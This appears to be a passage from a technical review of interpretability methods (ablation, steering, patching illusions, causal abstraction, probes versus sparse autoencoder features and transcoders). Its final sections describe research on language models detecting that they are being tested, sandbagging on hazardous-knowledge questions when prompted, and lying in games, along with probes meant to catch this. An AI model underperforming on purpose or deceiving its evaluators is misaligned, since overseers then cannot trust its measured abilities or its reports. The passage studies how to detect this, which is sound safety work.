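Ablating a unit may have no effect because the network has another copy of the information. Suppose two neurons are each 1 when a dog is present, and the next layer adds them and caps the total at 1. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the network miss every dog. Testing the neurons one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

Some training methods encourage such copies. Dropout switches off a random share of neurons at each training step, so the network can't depend on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that copying information into several directions can make a network robust to this. In their experiments, networks trained with dropout tolerated the loss of about as many neurons as dropout had switched off at each step. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels broke down much faster than networks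 trained on the correct labels.

Sparse autoencoders may split one concept over several features. Removing one of these features leaves the others in place, so ablation underestimates the role of the group, whereas adding one feature's direction can bring out the behaviour by itself. Partly for this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, used steering instead of ablation. Steering in both directions can also reveal effects that a feature's name wouldn't suggest. Some narrative features, for example, made the model behave like an assistant when the researchers steered them negatively.

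Steering can put the network in states it never reaches in normal use. *Many Are My Names* acknowledges this and, by convention, bases the steering strength on each feature's highest activity. If a behaviour appears only at an unnatural strength, the experiment shows that steering can produce it, but the network may not produce it with ordinary inputs. A researcher can reduce this doubt by checking that the effect begins within the feature's usual range and grows steadily with the steering strength.

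### Dormant pathways

Activation patching uses values from real inputs, but Makelov and colleagues show that it can still mislead. A direction can combine one part that tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output with another that could affect the output but doesn't normally vary with the concept. Patching along that direction activates the second part, a dormant pathway, and changes the output. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the network itself uses that direction to represent the concept.

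For example, a network might have three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 are both 1 when the input contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and neuron 3 is always 0. The output is neuron 1 plus twice neuron 3, so neuron 2 has no effect on the output, and neuron 3 would have one only if it were not 0. The activation vector is (1, 1, 0) with a dog, which gives an output of 1, and (0, 0, 0) without one, which gives 0.

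The direction (0, 0.71, 0.71) leaves out neuron 1, but the dog vector still has a component of 0.71 along it. Patching this component into the vector without a dog gives (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the output is 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as for a real dog. The network actually detects dogs with neuron 1, so the experiment wrongly suggests that it uses this direction. Patching neuron 2 or neuron 3 alone would have no effect, so testing the parts of the direction separately would expose the illusion.

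In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their directions. If they are right, dormant pathways may be less of a danger in careful experiments. The three-neuron example still shows that a successful patch along one direction doesn't prove the network normally uses it.

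### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Researchers also use patching to test whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. In this approach, called causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm with intermediate variables and look for the part of the network that corresponds to each variable. For example, an algorithm could decide whether four items satisfy (*a* = *b*) = (*c* = *d*) by first working out whether *a* equals *b* and whether *c* equals *d*, then comparing the two answers. If some direction holds the answer for *a* and *b*, patching in its value from another input should have the same effect on the network's output as making the same swap in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

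The parts need not be neurons or directions. Researchers can first pass the activation vector through an invertible function, called an alignment map, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then convert the vector back. With a linear map, this amounts to patching along directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that almost any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, provided that:

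- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- no two inputs give the same activation vector at any layer;
- every layer has some activation vector that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation vector identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. It can find the input, work out the value of the algorithm's variable, and store that value in the numbers the researcher will swap. After the swap, it can convert the result into an activation vector that produces the output the algorithm requires. Because the map computes the variable, the network only has to give different inputs different activation vectors. The two-neuron network fails this condition, since "none" and "all three" share a vector,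 but Sutter and colleagues show that language models with random weights almost certainly meet it if one ignores rounding.

Their experiments show that a computer can learn such maps in practice. On the four-item task, a nonlinear map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy even with an untrained network. They also tested Pythia language models on texts in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, it aligned almost perfectly with Pythia models of every size while their weights were still random. Two of those models were too small to do the task even after full training.

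A strong enough alignment map can carry out the algorithm by itself, just as a strong enough probe can recognise dogs by itself. Intervening on the network doesn't remove this problem, because the map determines what the intervention does.

The natural reply is that researchers must restrict the map. Linear maps aligned almost perfectly only with the fully trained Pythia model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own as the model trained. A linear alignment is therefore much more informative than a nonlinear one, although Sutter and colleagues note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself and so may also have learned part of the task. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, and recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the network encodes the information linearly.

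*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice as part of the general question of which interventions count as evidence that a network carries out an algorithm. It notes that nobody had yet found a nonlinear encoding of such a variable in a pretrained large language model, though researchers had found one in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. This somewhat supports the linear restriction, but less than it seems to, because researchers who search mostly with linear maps will mostly find linear encodings.

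Testing on new inputs is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, as expected if it had memorised names rather than found the variable for their order. Their other tests, which used new texts with familiar names, did not reveal this. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the alignment is just as good there, the alignment is not evidence that the network learned the algorithm during training.

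## The three methods applied to the same concepts

Neurons, linear probes and learned features each give one number per input, so researchers can score all three on the same labelled concept. A probe can use any direction in the layer, including that of a neuron or a ReLU feature, so with enough labelled data it should be at least as accurate as either. These comparisons are therefore useful mainly for showing how large the gap is and how the results change when researchers measure something other than accuracy on labels.

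### Single neurons and combinations of neurons

In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi compared single neurons with weighted combinations of neurons in AlexNet. They used the labelled photographs behind Network Dissection, which cover more than a thousand colours, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each concept, they picked the neuron that did best on the training images and also fitted a weight for every neuron in the same layer. They then tested both on new images, at deciding whether the concept appeared and at marking the area that showed it.

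Depending on the layer, the combination did at least as well as the best neuron for 85 to 90 per cent of concepts on the first task and 76 to 92 per cent on the second. For some colours it scored four times as high as the best neuron. Using only some of the layer's neurons was enough. In the last convolutional layer, accuracy levelled off at about 15 neurons for scenes and by 50 for most other categories.

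Overfitting is a more likely cause of these exceptions than localist coding. In the last convolutional layer, the combination did worse than a single neuron on 133 concepts in the first task, and 103 of these had at most 20 training images that showed the concept. The exceptions are not evidence of localist coding, because a combination should at least tie with a neuron that carries all of the layer's information about a concept.

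Colin and colleagues compared how well people could make sense of individual neurons and of directions that combine neurons. They started with 80 neurons in ResNet-50. For each one, they took the 300 images that activated it most, used a dictionary method to describe the layer's activity on those images with ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time.

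| Experiment | Correct for neurons | Correct for directions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Images chosen to make the subject matter less of a clue | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Synthetic images added | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The directions had a larger advantage over the neurons in deeper layers. But the neurons also did well, and the test used only images that strongly activated each unit, which are the images where neurons look most coherent. Colin and colleagues call the score a loose proxy for interpretability, since people can group images correctly without being able to say what the images share.

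They also found that setting a direction's activity to zero usually lowered the network's output score more than setting a neuron's activity to zero. This is weaker evidence that the network relies on the directions. Each direction was chosen for being the strongest of ten that together approximate the whole activation vector, so removing it takes away much more activity than removing one neuron does. A fairer test would remove the same amount of activity in both cases.

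### Probes and learned features

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary probes with SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The ordinary probes used activation vectors from the language model Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

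SAE probes beat ordinary probes on only 2.2 per cent of the datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues also considered a researcher who tries every method on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With SAE probes among the options, this researcher would choose them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result on new data would be slightly worse than without them. SAE probes didn't help when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common or when some labels were wrong.

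*Position* attributes the result to an SAE's reconstruction losing some of the information in the activation vector. This loss limits how well an SAE probe can do with plenty of data, but it doesn't explain why the probe also fails with little data, where a short list of relevant features should have given it an advantage.

Part of the explanation may be that the features don't match the concepts closely enough. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature was not active on the French phrase at all, so it detected some English words rather than the kind of room.

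Its name, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this. Other names were wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

A single feature did better than a probe in one task, which was to judge whether sentences are grammatical. By majority vote, three language models classed a quarter of the dataset's sentences as mislabeled. On those sentences, a feature that responds to ungrammatical text agreed with the corrected labels much more often than an ordinary probe did. The probe had learned from the wrong labels. The feature's direction was fixed before the labels were used, so when a feature disagrees with the labels, the labels may be wrong.

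*Position* mainly argues that such comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. In concept detection, the researcher supplies the concept, but other research aims to discover it, for example when someone wants to know what makes people click on a news headline. Training a probe requires labels, whereas an SAE can provide thousands of candidate concepts without them. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) similarly treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels.

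This division of labour is sensible, but discovery still requires detection, because someone has to check each candidate against labelled examples. Even then, the feature for "living room" would have passed any check in English. Probes can also reveal unexpected concepts. One SAE feature distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same flaw in the dataset by looking at which words most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

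PolarBERT, a model from particle physics, provides a clearer case of a concept that a probe can decode but no feature matches. It uses data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records light produced by neutrinos. The model summarises each event in 256 numbers and uses them to estimate the direction the neutrino came from. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 1,024 features on these summaries. To pass their tests, a feature had to predict a concept on new events, and still predict it after the researchers matched events for brightness, number of light pulses and other properties. One feature that passed responds to bright events with few noisy pulses. Its AUROC was 0.91, or 0.79 after matching.

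A linear probe could also predict how far off PolarBERT's estimated direction would be. It distinguished the quarter of events with the largest errors from the quarter with the smallest with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the tests for this. The SAE probably hadn't lost the information, because its reconstructions accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variance and changed the estimated direction by only 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees when the researchers replaced every summary with the average one.

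More likely, many features each carry a little of the information. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a small network to predict the error from the same 256 numbers. The predicted error rose by roughly a third when they removed the feature for bright, clean events, and roughly doubled when they removed a family of 194 features that are more active on cleaner events. A model can be wrong about an event for many reasons, so the error need not be a single concept inside the model.

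Removing the feature for bright, clean events changed the error in the estimated direction by only 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing an unrelated feature did. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that "represented but not used" describes a relation between a representation and a particular task. An ablation that has no effect on one output therefore doesn't show that the network never uses the information.

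### Two hundred neurons for subject and verb

If a network spreads its concepts over many neurons, explaining a behaviour neuron by neuron should take far more units than explaining it with learned features. Arora and colleagues tested this on how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the behaviour:

1. Estimate how much each unit contributes to the model's preference for the right verb.
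2. Keep the units with the highest estimates and set all the others to their average activity.
3. Measure how much of the preference survives.

If *m* is the average preference for the right verb, the circuit's faithfulness is

(*m* with only the circuit intact − *m* with every unit averaged) ÷ (*m* for the whole model − *m* with every unit averaged).

A perfect circuit scores 1. Averaging the circuit and leaving everything else intact should bring the same ratio down to 0.

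About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers had usually measured neurons at the mixed output of a block and had used a noisier method to estimate each unit's contribution.

The finding is strong evidence against the view that individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things to describe a computation compactly, but it doesn't show that the 200 neurons are selective for singular or plural. The test sentences follow a few templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars". A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and recipes could belong to the circuit, because the test sentences include no recipes.

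### Transcoder features that are neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked what transcoders add to the neurons they are meant to replace. Transcoder features, SAE features and neurons each have an encoder direction and a decoder direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if both of its directions closely match those of a single neuron, usually with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7.

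In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a minority of each dictionary, but on average they were active more than ten times as often as other features. They typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity in the later layers and were much less common in the early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders from different random seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

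| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features | Share of neuron features found again with another seed | Share of other features found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 94% | 9% |
| 128,000 | 11,800 | 94% | 5% |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 91% | 1% |

Neuron features also accounted for nearly all the agreement between transcoders and the original layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in the input affect the transcoder's output and the original layer's output. On a scale where 1 means the patterns match perfectly, a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and all its other features together scored about 0.05. In a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the relevant neuron features cut accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

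The abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer is slightly too strong. In the largest transcoder, about half of the features that reappeared were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that many other features reappear in a different type of transcoder, which they did not analyse. The whole transcoder's score of 0.3 is also low, so part of the finding is that transcoders copy a layer's computation poorly.

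Neurons did much worse on rare concepts. For each of 1,500 pairs of consecutive words, the researchers found the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected the pair. They then looked at the passage that activated each unit most strongly. The transcoder feature was responding to the right pair in 75.6 per cent of cases and the neuron in almost none, even though the neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988.

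Both results can be true because the pairs are rare, as Monarchs were for the butterfly neuron in AlexNet. If a pair occurs once in 100,000 words and the test examples resemble ordinary text, an AUROC of 0.988 means that, on average, about 1,200 other words activate the neuron more strongly than the pair does.

The common view that neurons are the wrong unit combines two claims. The first is that a neuron responds to a mixture of things. This is still true of most neurons over their whole range of activity, but when most active, the neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. The second claim is that the network computes with a different set of units, which a dictionary can uncover. There is now good evidence against this in later layers, because the most stable and faithful part of the dictionaries consisted of neurons.

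Dictionaries may still help separate the concepts that a neuron mixes. Gemma 3 4B activates three polysemantic neurons in one layer to translate the Russian word for "red". The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features. The same doubt applies to the features for word pairs, which may be compounds like "dog-and-car" in the two-neuron network.

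### Explaining the disagreements

Each pattern of disagreement has several possible explanations, and the comparison that revealed it is usually not enough to distinguish between them. The table lists a test for each.

| Result | Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe works, but no feature matches | The probe detects something that accompanies the concept | The probe fails where the two come apart |
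| | The SAE lost the information | A probe fitted to the rebuilt vectors fails too |
| | Several features share the concept | A probe that uses a few features together works |
| | This particular dictionary missed the concept | Another seed, size or layer gives a matching feature |
| A feature matches, but no neuron does | The network spreads the concept over several neurons | The feature reappears with other seeds, and changing it has effects that changing any one neuron doesn't |
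| | The researcher looked at mixed coordinates | A selective neuron appears just after the nonlinear function |
| | Sparsity rewarded a compound | The network responds to the compound just as it does to its parts together |
| A neuron is selective but misses many cases | It detects one variety of the concept | The missed cases have something in common |
| | Several neurons divide the concept between them | A few neurons together find the missed cases |
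| | It detects a different property | It responds to new inputs that have that property but not the concept |

The two-neuron network shows how a probe can succeed when no single feature matches the concept. Suppose an SAE has learned six features, one for each non-zero state, so that "dog" and "dog and car" are separate features. If each concept appears in one picture in ten, the feature for a dog alone is active for 81 per cent of pictures with dogs, because the rest also contain a car or a tree. If each concept appears in half of all pictures, that feature is active for only 25 per cent. A probe that adds up the three features involving dogs detects 99 per cent of dogs in the first case and 75 per cent in the second, the most that the layer allows. A researcher who tried only single features might conclude that the SAE had lost much of the information about dogs.

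Real SAEs lose information, and standard measures of quality don't show which information is lost. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proved that two SAEs can have equal reconstruction error and equal sparsity but preserve different concepts for linear probes. Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an added penalty for changing linear probes' predictions, which reduced those changes by about 11 per cent without increasing reconstruction error. In a comparison on another model, however, probes limited to a few features did no better with the penalty than without it. Keeping a concept decodable and giving it its own feature are separate problems, so it is worth testing for each.

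Steering alone can't identify a compound. In the two-neuron network, adding the "dog-and-car" direction has exactly the same effect as adding both the dog and car directions, because it is their sum. The compound would be a separate concept for the network only if later layers responded to the pair in a way that the two parts don't explain. To test a word-pair feature, a researcher could compare its effect on the predicted next word with the combined effect of the features for the two words.

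The feature for "living room" is a good example of how to test missed cases. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version. The missed cases had an obvious common property that the researchers could change while keeping the meaning. Nobody has found such a property for the Monarch neuron. One could photograph Monarchs at different angles and against different backgrounds, and add other orange insects, to test whether the neuron detects a particular view of the butterfly or some pattern that other things share.

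### Detecting that a test is a test

A language model that can tell when people are testing it might behave differently, for example by underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability in Llama 3.3 70B with both probes and SAE features.

Each probe's direction was the difference between two average activation vectors, one for test contexts and one for real use. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829. The probe the researchers used in later experiments scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length alone. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best of 80 layers using the same data they used to compute the scores, but the difference from the controls is still large.

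They then gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It normally got 58.6 per cent right, but only 15.6 per cent when prompted to underperform. They measured how much of this 43-point loss each intervention recovered.

| Intervention | Share of the loss recovered | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the probes' directions | Under 5% | Under 18% |
| Steering with a feature for Japanese emoticons | 21.8% | 25.0% |
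| Steering with the best of 15 SAE features | 25% | 26% |
| Adding text about deployment to the prompt | 83% | 51% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that SAE features can partly uncover sandbagging, and call the emoticon result unusual. The accuracies calculated from their figures suggest a simpler explanation. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25 per cent. A model that scores 15.6 per cent must be avoiding right answers it knows. Any steering that disrupts this avoidance without getting the model to use what it knows would raise accuracy to about 25 per cent, and steering with either feature raised it to about that level. With 1,000 questions, 26 per cent is too close to guessing to count as recovery.

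Features related to sandbagging, deception, tests or multiple-choice answers accounted for 12 of the 14 best results, which supports the researchers' conclusion. But features for multiple-choice answers are also the ones most likely to disrupt how the model picks an option. A better test would check whether the questions the steered model gets right are the same ones it normally gets right.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025), which tested how features affected a model's lying in a social deduction game, also found that a feature's name was a poor guide to its effects. Turning a feature named "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" up to its maximum made the model produce admissions of guilt. Of the features with names related to deception, only "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't.

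The test-awareness experiment can't establish that Llama encodes the concept without using it, even though a probe can decode the concept and steering with the probe has little effect. The model underperformed because a prompt told it to, so it could have kept doing so whether or not it thought it was in a test. The probes' small effect might also reflect the steering strength or the choice of layer. The experiment isn't a clean comparison of probes and SAE features either, because the best probes came from layers 23 and 24 and the SAE features from layer 50.

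The probe may also have detected the style of a test instead of its purpose. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts it classified as tests often had more formatting, and that it could classify mathematics questions from real users as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies six newer models by contrasting conversations from real users with benchmark questions, where style and purpose are again likely to vary together. To separate style from purpose, researchers would need benchmark questions written like casual messages and real requests written like exam questions.

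Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes to detect lies and tested them on four other kinds of lie told by the language model Mistral Small 3.1 24B. At the deeper of two layers, an ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on lies in which the model pretended to be something it wasn't, but only 0.13 on lies in which it denied knowing how to do something hazardous. Probes trained separately on each kind of lie, using the model's activity after a follow-up question about deception, scored between 0.82 and 1.00.

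An AUROC of 0.13 is far worse than guessing, so the probe was detecting some difference between honest answers and lies, but it usually scored the honest answers as more deceptive. It may partly detect whether the model goes along with a request, since the lies in this dataset are refusals to share knowledge. SAE features didn't solve the problem. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2 27B, Moustafa and colleagues found that probes on SAE features performed about as well as probes on ordinary activation vectors.

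*Telling FIBS* (2026) includes data for testing whether a deception probe detects falsehood or a deceptive role. The data come from the game *Among Us*, in which Impostors try to pass as ordinary Crewmates, and include true and false statements from players in both roles. A probe that detects falsehood should score a Crewmate's lies like an Impostor's lies, whereas a probe that detects the deceptive role should score an Impostor's true statements like its lies. Crewmates rarely lie, so models replayed the same situations with an instruction to state a particular falsehood, and that instruction may itself affect the wording. The same combinations of role and truth could be used to test a single neuron or an SAE feature. If a feature named "deception" is as active when an Impostor tells the truth as when it lies, the feature is tracking the role and not the lie.
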